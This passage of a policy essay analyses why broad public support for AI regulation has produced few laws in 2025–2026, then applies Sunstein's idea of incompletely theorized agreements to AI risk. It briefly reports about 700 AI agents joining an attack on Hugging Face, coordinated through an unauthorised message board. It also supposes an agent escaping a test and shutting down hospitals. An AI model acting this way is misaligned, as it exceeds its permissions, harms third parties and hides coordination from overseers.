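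The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also bypassed Congress. Its signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for acting on the auditors' reports. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, JD Vance, presented it as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

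The accord did less than voters wanted. In polls taken before and after it, majorities of both parties favored stricter regulation. The accord partly met this demand, since its outside audits resemble the independent safety standards that a large majority of adults supported. But a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments will give outsiders something to check. The president and six companies could make the accord without anyone else's consent, but neither Congress nor the courts can hold them to it.

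### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill, 215 to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Under the Senate's version, states that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Polls at the time showed support for regulation in general, which doesn't necessarily mean opposition to this ban. The decisive opposition came from within the Republican Party. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that a majority of Republican governors wrote to Congress against the ban. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republican senators valued the AI laws their own states had passed, while others worried about losing popular grants for internet access. Marsha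 Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a weaker, five-year version with the ban's sponsor, Ted Cruz. When she abandoned that deal and proposed removing the ban altogether, the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Cruz championed the ban and then voted to remove it (MeriTalk, *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*), presumably because he knew he had lost. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it stopped the states from acting, but she did not object to pre-emption in principle. The 99 senators agreed on one amendment, and many of them could have supported a different form of pre-emption soon afterwards.

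The administration tried again to pre-empt state AI laws in December 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order tells federal agencies to challenge certain state AI laws, make some federal funding depend on compliance, and propose a pre-emption law to Congress. It does not itself overturn any state law, as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* explains. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group campaigning against pre-emption, 56 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to block such efforts, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

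In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would require audits of the largest AI developers twice a year and, in exchange, bar states from regulating AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year ban.

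Obernolte and Trahan followed in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making these federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that after a year of such attempts, none of the main ones had become a statute.

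People who wanted states to keep regulating AI have so far got their way, but they needed only for Congress to do nothing. The obstacles that stop Congress from regulating AI also stop it from blocking state regulation.

### Laws that changed before they took effect

Colorado's 2024 act, the most far-reaching state law on AI, aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating when companies use them to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked for changes before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged him to veto it, complaining that legislators had rushed it through without properly assessing its effects.

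For almost two years, nobody could agree on changes to Colorado's AI law. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, dropped his own rewrite in 2025 because few of the groups involved backed it. Two competing bills then failed over whether the developer of an AI system, the business using it, or both should be liable when it discriminates. Legislators instead postponed the law from February to June 2026.

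In October 2025 Polis convened a working group that met in private. Business and technology groups often disagreed with civil rights and labour groups, but in March 2026 the working group unanimously backed a replacement law. Under its plan, developers and users of AI would each be liable in proportion to their own fault, and only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), legislators introduced the bill on 1 May and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May.

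Agreement among the groups that had been blocking each other seems to have ended a two-year stalemate in two weeks. The groups were also under pressure because the old law was due to take effect on 30 June, and xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging it in court. Without the deadline, some groups might have held out for better terms.

The groups reached agreement partly by dropping the requirements they had disagreed about. The new law no longer requires companies to run formal risk programmes, assess the impact of AI systems or audit them for bias, according to National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool plays a meaningful part in such a decision, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and let them ask for a human review. The privacy group EPIC objected that the state had removed important safety and testing requirements.

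Most Americans wanted more regulation at the time. Few of them would have had an opinion on Colorado's impact assessments, so we can't infer what they thought of the new law. But the case shows that officials can weaken a rule while the public wants stricter regulation, as long as the organised groups agree.

The EU AI Act had broader support than Colorado's first law. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text, and in March the European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46. In a Eurobarometer survey that year, 84 per cent of Europeans said that AI in the workplace needed careful management. The act's heaviest duties, which cover "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

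In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Voters were not the main source of the pressure. The act's bans on certain practices and its duties for developers of general-purpose models stayed in place.

Colorado and the EU both passed laws whose main duties would start about two years later. During that time, companies could see what compliance would cost, but nobody had yet received an explanation or won an appeal under the new rules. Patashnik found that reforms last when people and firms have a stake in them, and hardly anyone has a stake in a law before its main duties start. A long delay helps companies prepare, but opponents can also use it to organise before the law has defenders.

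### Laws on frontier developers

The state laws that deal most directly with catastrophic risk are those on frontier developers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. In three polls by the AI Policy Institute, between 59 and 70 per cent of Californians supported it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 per cent in favour, after respondents were told that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

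A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Experts he convened after the veto had recommended greater transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before he signed it. The legislature changed its demands until the governor and at least one major developer could accept them, without needing to persuade the public.

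New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws while citizens and experts still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was.

Utah came close to passing a similar law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee passed it without dissent. The White House then told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in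 the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

Republican voters in his district evidently did not punish him for defying the White House, though they may have chosen him for other reasons. The bill failed because a few officials whose approval it needed would not give it. As Democrats, Newsom and Hochul had much less reason to listen to the Trump administration, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

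### Why majority support has not produced a federal law

When few people base their vote on an issue, politicians can ignore a popular idea with little risk. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, avoided taking a position on blocking state AI laws, saying that nobody had brought it to the leadership yet. According to the Demand Progress poll, most of his party's voters wanted him to fight the effort, but he had little reason to think they would abandon him if he didn't.

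The midterm elections have probably made that problem worse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus and a long list of investigations that Democrats have promised. It also relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, warns that growing public attention could fade unless it is tied to popular policy ideas.

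Even a bill that politicians want to pass can be stopped at several stages, so it can be likely to pass each one and still be likely to fail overall. Suppose a bill has to clear a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then get the president's signature. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each of these five stages, assuming it has passed the earlier ones, its chance of becoming law is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent.

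In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, assuming everyone voted. A licensing law that Trump opposes would therefore need votes from a large minority of his own party, even if most of the public supported it.

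Lobbyists benefit from this because they only have to defeat a popular bill at one stage, or persuade legislators to change a clause that few voters will notice. They don't always succeed. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and he signed it anyway. The industry also failed to save the ten-year ban, and heavy election spending did not obviously buy its networks more influence. Lobbying seems to have achieved more on details and dates, in Colorado and in the EU, than in open votes on whether to regulate at all.

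People who all want regulation can also block it by disagreeing about the details. Suppose 70 of the 100 senators want audits of frontier developers, but 35 of them will vote for a bill only if it overrides state laws and the other 35 only if it doesn't. Neither version can get more than 35 votes from the group, so the audits fail even though 70 senators want them.

The FRONTIER Act shows signs of this problem, because Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. The same split appeared at a debate in Washington on 1 December between Fiefia and the heads of EPIC and CCIA. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three thought AI needed more oversight but disagreed about whether a national law should replace state ones. Public opinion offers little guidance, because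 many Americans are unsure who should take the lead.

On 22 November the National Governors Association proposed a possible compromise in which the federal government would oversee national and international risks, while the states would keep control over how people use AI in areas they already regulate. The association has members from both parties, and PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* presents the proposal as a bipartisan agreement. Congress would handle biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and Colorado could still regulate the use of AI in hiring. This division would not settle the harder question of whether states like California could keep their own laws on frontier developers.

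### Other explanations

The gap between public opinion and law may be smaller than it looks, since the accord or audits might satisfy some people who want more regulation. That does not explain decisions to reduce regulation, such as the revocation of Biden's order.

Congress may also be failing to act on technology in general, rather than on AI in particular. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, but the House never voted on it. Congress can still act when a proposal is narrow and the victims are easy to identify. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it.

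Congress can also pass a contested bill. On 20 November 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up approval of projects on federal land, including data centres and renewable energy. Fourteen Democrats and an independent joined most Republicans, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). On 1 December 46 House Democrats helped send it to Trump, as Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) reports. Less than a month earlier, voters around the country had sided with opponents of data centres in nearly every local ballot about them.

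The bill's supporters argued mainly that it would make energy and housing cheaper, so passing it did not simply defy public opinion. But its passage suggests that the Senate's 60-vote rule does not make legislation impossible. Supporters found enough votes in both parties and had no reason to fear a veto from Trump, who promotes data centres, whereas no bill to restrict AI developers has had both advantages.

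Finally, some leaders may believe that strict regulation would be a mistake. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the race with China as the dominant concern about AI in Congress. A president who thinks a slowdown would hand the lead to China has a reason to resist regulation regardless of lobbying, and would probably resist it even if voters cared more. If low salience was the main obstacle, the 2026 elections should lead to a federal law within the next two years, even under Trump, but if leaders' beliefs were the obstacle, a law will probably have to wait until they change their minds or leave office.

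### What a few cases can establish

These cases are well known because they provoked arguments, so they are not typical. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, and 131 of them, about 12 per cent, became law. Most of the rest failed with little notice, so a history of famous laws leaves them out. Public support might have helped bills a great deal, without guaranteeing success, if the 131 were much more popular than the others, but it would not have helped if they were no more popular.

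The cases also cannot show what happens when most people oppose regulation, because most people favoured it in every case. Legislators in California and New York might never have considered a law on frontier developers if 70 per cent of voters had opposed one. Public support could therefore be necessary for such laws, though not sufficient. But the cases do show that governments can adopt rules on AI before people agree about how dangerous it is.

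The eight decisions are also not independent of each other. New York copied parts of California's law, Colorado's first act resembled the EU's, and the Trump administration's campaign against state laws affected both Colorado and Utah. A single influence, such as the wish to avoid driving AI companies away, could therefore explain several of the outcomes.

Most of the rules are also too new to judge whether they work. California's law on frontier developers has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Colorado's start in January 2027. Researchers could learn more by measuring support for every AI bill in several states before the vote and recording which groups opposed each one. They would then have to follow for years the laws that passed, to find out whether companies obeyed them and whether the harm they targeted became less common.

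## Acting on shared policies without shared beliefs

Three American states regulated frontier developers while experts still disagreed about the danger. People with such deep differences can still decide things together through what Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they accept a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Some AI policy specialists have adopted this as a strategy. It works well for cheap measures that also have everyday benefits, but much less well for expensive ones meant mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

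### Agreement on particulars

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that a society whose members disagree sharply about basic values can still have law because they mostly avoid arguing about those values. They agree on a result and on a narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper theory open. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because an obscure plant may contain a medicine.

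Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges with different theories of punishment can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense and that the defendant broke it. John Rawls was more interested in the opposite case, where people who disagree about particulars agree on abstract principles.

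Sunstein also uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on an abstraction whose meaning stays open. For example, legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving officials to work out what those words require. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argues that people need agreements on abstractions such as free speech to write a constitution, and agreements on particular practices to live under it. Wide American support for AI guardrails is an agreement on an abstraction, whereas a duty to admit an auditor twice a year would be a particular practice.

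Sunstein's main examples come from courts, where judges with different outlooks have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. He thinks that leaving each other's deepest convictions alone is also a form of respect. The US Sentencing Commission did something similar. Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice who had served on the commission, explained that its members based their guidelines on past practice because they could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness.

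Sunstein suggests his account may extend to democratic politics, though he gives high-level principles a larger role there than in court. The comparison with courts is also limited because a judge has to decide the case, while a legislature can let a bill die. An AI policy acceptable to people with different beliefs may therefore still fail if nothing forces them to decide. Colorado's working group reached agreement with a deadline approaching, which put its members in something like a judge's position.

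### From courts to AI policy

Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI in 2021. They worried about a split between researchers who studied present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who studied the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. If the two groups competed in public for attention, politicians might treat them as rival interest groups rather than as experts.

Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement where the underlying dispute is intractable and the practical problem is urgent. A dispute is intractable if nobody is likely to settle it soon, or if people lack the time to work through it. The dispute over catastrophic risk is probably intractable. Urgency is harder to establish because it is part of the dispute, and someone who expects AI to develop slowly has less reason to set the argument aside. Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume urgency and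 that others could contest this.

For example, a scientist worried about disinformation and another worried about the open development of very advanced systems could both support norms of caution before publishing research that criminals could misuse. Another example is regulation of technologies that let companies or governments shape what people think. Some would support it because of surveillance today, and others because they fear that one generation could use AI to impose its values on all later ones.

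Stix and Maas support their argument with three episodes from the history of other technologies. In 1975, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The research had raised fears of new infectious diseases and ethical worries about reshaping life. The conference is widely seen as a landmark, and its openness may have helped politicians discuss the technology sensibly.

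A different group of scientists opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. During the 1950s and 1960s, they stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited such systems.

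Nanotechnology is the failure in the set. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued publicly over whether tiny machines could build things molecule by molecule. Media coverage reduced a field full of uncertainties to two irreconcilable camps. Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

These episodes are better evidence that united experts have influence than that people can unite without shared beliefs. The scientists who opposed missile defence had a common theory of nuclear deterrence, so they largely agreed on the reasons for their position. Asilomar is a closer example of agreement without shared beliefs, but the scientists there were mainly setting rules for their own laboratories. Nanotechnology kept its political support despite the quarrel over it, and the United States authorised a large research programme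 in the same month that the debate appeared in print. All three episodes concern small professional communities, so they provide little evidence about what a divided public would accept.

### How cost limits the overlap

Which policies a divided group can share depends largely on what they cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that three groups put its probability at 0.1 per cent, 2 per cent and 20 per cent. They are considering three policies:

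- Audits of the leading developers cost 1 unit and cut the risk by 10 per cent.
- Licences for developers cost 5 units and cut it by 30 per cent.
- A halt to the training of larger models costs 100 units and cuts it by 80 per cent.

Each policy also brings 2 units of ordinary benefit, such as better computer security. A policy's net value to a group is the expected loss it prevents, plus the ordinary benefit, minus its cost. For the group at 2 per cent, the net value of audits is 0.02 × 0.10 × 1,000 + 2 − 1 = 3 units. The table gives the net value of each policy to each group.

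| Probability of catastrophe | Audits | Licences | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +1.1 | −2.7 | −97.2 |
| 2% | +3.0 | +3.0 | −82.0 |
| 20% | +21.0 | +57.0 | +62.0 |
| Groups in favour | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three groups back audits, two back licences and only one backs a halt. The more expensive policies have less support, even though they remove more of the risk. A group supports licences only if it puts the probability above 1 per cent, and a halt only above 12.25 per cent. Audits have no threshold because their ordinary benefit exceeds their cost even if the probability is zero.

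The groups also back audits for different reasons. For the most sceptical group, 2 of the 2.1 units of benefit are ordinary ones. For the most worried group, 20 of the 22 units come from the lower risk of catastrophe. Without the ordinary benefit, audits would be worth −0.9 units to the sceptics, and the groups would no longer agree on them. Stix and Maas cite a similar point by the risk researcher Seth Baum, who noted that policies to make society more resilient to catastrophes often have near-term benefits too, so people can support them without agreeing on the deeper reasons.

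The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations of this kind as a basis for policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from an exact model of the game. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, argues that neither method is available for AI risk, so forecasters rely on personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This weakens any argument for licences or a halt that depends on a particular estimate. It matters much less for audits, which all three groups support even though their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

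### Opposing forecasts, common policies

Narayanan and Kapoor also took part in the best-known attempt to find such an overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass humans. In November 2025 the three published an essay in Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

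The essay lists 11 points of agreement, several of them about policy. The writers agree that the law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, and that governments should hire people who understand the technology and can follow what the industry is doing. They also agree that whistleblowers and independent researchers need legal protection, and that nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which many people who fear AI would dispute.

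All of them think a secret "intelligence explosion" would be dangerous. In this scenario, AI systems that improve AI systems would produce very rapid gains in ability, and only the company involved would know. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would produce such rapid gains, because progress also depends on slow feedback from the real world. But they too want outsiders to find out quickly if they are wrong.

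The remaining disagreements are large and concern "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon, and thought humans would keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

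The two sides also differ on how to keep advanced AI safe. They agree that alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations, is unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects. "AI 2027" predicts that those controls will fail as systems become superhuman, and therefore treats alignment as essential.

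Six writers cannot represent everyone interested in AI policy. Both sides wanted mandatory transparency and took part in the exercise willingly, whereas the White House opposed even Utah's modest bill on safety plans and incident reports. The essay shows that people with very different forecasts can support the same policies, but not that people who want rules for developers can do so with people who don't.

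### How the shared forecasts have fared

The writers also made joint forecasts, several of which were tested by events in 2026. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score was about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that included features designed by OpenAI. Humans can solve every task, so whether AI has matched them depends on which figure one uses. On either figure, progress has been at least as fast as the writers expected.

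Their prediction that AI would mostly remain a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods, has held up less well. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about three days, and the agents coordinated it through a message board that nobody had authorised. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described this in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents did not just wait for instructions, though that does not make them "strong AGI".

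The writers also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but the company warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematics is also a favourable case for AI because it needs no laboratory. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended questions from unpublished machine-learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The forecast now looks doubtful for mathematics and more plausible for other fields.

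The fear of a secret intelligence explosion has become more concrete. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). Publishing the figure is the kind of openness the joint essay asked for, but Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind it, so the public still has to trust the company.

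None of this has brought the two sides' beliefs noticeably closer. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. In May Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on the drawbacks of extraordinary government intervention, announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). According to Stephen Downes, an education researcher who disagrees with the essay, they object that such interventions restrict people because of harms that have not happened, limit the liberty of those not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Their essay doesn't contradict the joint list of policies, but they reject the kind of measure that a forecast of short timelines might seem to justify.

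### Resilience

The alternative that Narayanan and Kapoor favour is resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm, whatever form the harm takes. In their account for the Knight Institute, it includes preparation before anything goes wrong as well as limiting the damage afterwards. They divide resilience policies into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret", meaning that they would help whatever happens to AI:

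- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency from developers and technical expertise in government;
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and help for software developers who use AI to fix security flaws.

The remaining policies would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. One is encouraging companies to release powerful models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would probably oppose such releases, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

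This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the two outlooks usually fails. In the invented example, the groups disagreed about the probability of catastrophe but agreed about what each policy would do. In reality, people also disagree about whether a policy makes the world safer. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate economic and political power, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends. If the group that put the risk at 2 per cent believed that licences would do 4 units of harm by protecting large companies from competition, its net value for licences would fall from +3 to −1, and it would oppose them without having changed its estimate of the risk.

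A halfway policy can be worse than either extreme. If a government allowed downloads of all but the most powerful models, one side might object that the models it allows are already dangerous, and the other that the restriction protects the largest companies. Measures such as incident reporting avoid this problem because neither side has to give anything up.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their outlook and that of "AI 2027" each have their own assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence. These support one another, so a person who takes some beliefs from each outlook may end up with an inconsistent mixture. The two sides also struggle to ask each other useful questions. The other side wants to know what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such detailed forecasts make sense only within the "AI 2027" outlook.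 They conclude that common ground in policy matters more than agreement in beliefs, and that if people cannot manage even the easy measures, there is little hope for radical ones.

Some people have accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's policies while rejecting their outlook. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that their policy conclusions may be right precisely because AI is unlike earlier technologies, so the United States must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. Its author also wants the West to keep control over the direction of AI, so the agreement might end if Narayanan and Kapoor's approach led to the free release of a model that China's armed forces could use.

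The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the US military, published a related proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It recommends that the United States try to avoid strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This could appeal to people with very different forecasts, but it leaves the pace of development to others, and anyone who thinks the pace is itself the danger would regard that as taking a side.

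### Agreement between rival states

Governments that distrust each other are even less likely to settle their differences before they agree on policy. Stix and Maas cite the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a global example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Its drafters came from many religious and political traditions, and they agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them. The declaration was not a binding treaty, however. Governments did not adopt the two covenants that turned it into legal duties until 1966, and the covenants took another ten years to come into force.

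The ABM Treaty was much more specific. It limited where each side could place its missile defences, and each could use satellites to check that the other complied. The two governments therefore did not have to trust each other or share a view of politics. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 because it worried about missiles from smaller states. Governments could find it harder to write a similar treaty on AI, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing.

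Predd and colleagues, also at RAND, propose a starting point for agreement between rivals. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their own future and relations between competing powers are stable enough to make that possible. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, they think that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course. Both governments could accept this while disagreeing about democracy, Taiwan and which of them should lead in AI. But an agreement this abstract leaves the hard decisions for later. Each government might still decide that the best way to protect its self-determination is to build the most powerful AI first.

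The two governments took a more practical step in September 2026. After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

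The two sides agreed to meet despite using different names for the talks. The difference may even have helped, because each government can describe the talks at home in its own terms. The American name suggests talks about systems more capable than humans, while the Chinese name could cover any question about AI. The difference could become a problem when they set an agenda, if one side wants to discuss loss of control and the other restrictions on the sale of advanced chips.

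The incident channel depends less on a common understanding of AI. Suppose an AI agent developed in one country escapes from a test and shuts down hospitals in the other. Both governments would want a quick way to say it was an accident, even if they disagreed about its cause. Such a channel costs little and would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack, much as audits have ordinary benefits in the invented example. A joint limit on training larger models would cost far more, and each side would need a way to detect cheating by the other.

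### Vague, brittle or too weak

Stix and Maas accept that agreements made without shared beliefs can be too vague to change anything. If the parties agree only that developers should act "responsibly", they gain no usable rule and have also stopped discussing their differences. Codes of AI ethics have often had this effect, since companies and governments endorse similar principles and then interpret them differently. Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on something as concrete as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

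The joint essay in Asterisk is more specific than most codes, but it leaves open who would choose the auditors and what would happen to a developer that failed an audit. Settling such details can drive supporters away, as the dispute over whether federal rules should override state laws has shown. An agreement on particulars is useful only if its supporters still accept it once it is written as a rule that someone could break.

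These agreements can also break down without warning. People who have never discussed their reasons do not know which changes would end their alliance, a weakness that Stix and Maas call brittleness. In the invented example, the most sceptical group values audits almost entirely for their ordinary benefits. If those benefits fell from 2 units to 0.5, audits would be worth −0.4 units to that group, and it would want to repeal them. The most worried group might not expect this, since audits would still be worth 19.5 units to it.

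Agreements that rest on shared beliefs can also break down when the beliefs change. The parties can reduce this risk by stating in advance when they will review the policy and what evidence would justify a stricter or looser one. Both sides of the joint essay were working on measurements that would help show which of their forecasts is coming true. If they could agree on a measurement before knowing the result, the side whose forecast was wrong would find the result harder to dismiss.

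The most serious objection comes from people who think the danger is high. In the example, the group at 20 per cent expects a loss of 200 units from catastrophe if nobody acts. Audits would reduce this to 180 units, licences to 140 and a halt to 40. If that group is right, audits, the only policy that everyone supports, would leave nine-tenths of the expected loss in place. Legislators might also treat audits as proof that they have dealt with the problem, and public demand for further regulation could fall once a law has passed.

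The worried group values audits at 21 units and a halt at 62. If accepting audits ruled out a halt, the group should refuse them only if it thought refusal gave a better than 34 per cent chance of winning a halt. It probably wouldn't think so, because the other two groups strongly oppose a halt. If audits do not rule out stricter measures, the group has no reason to refuse audits.

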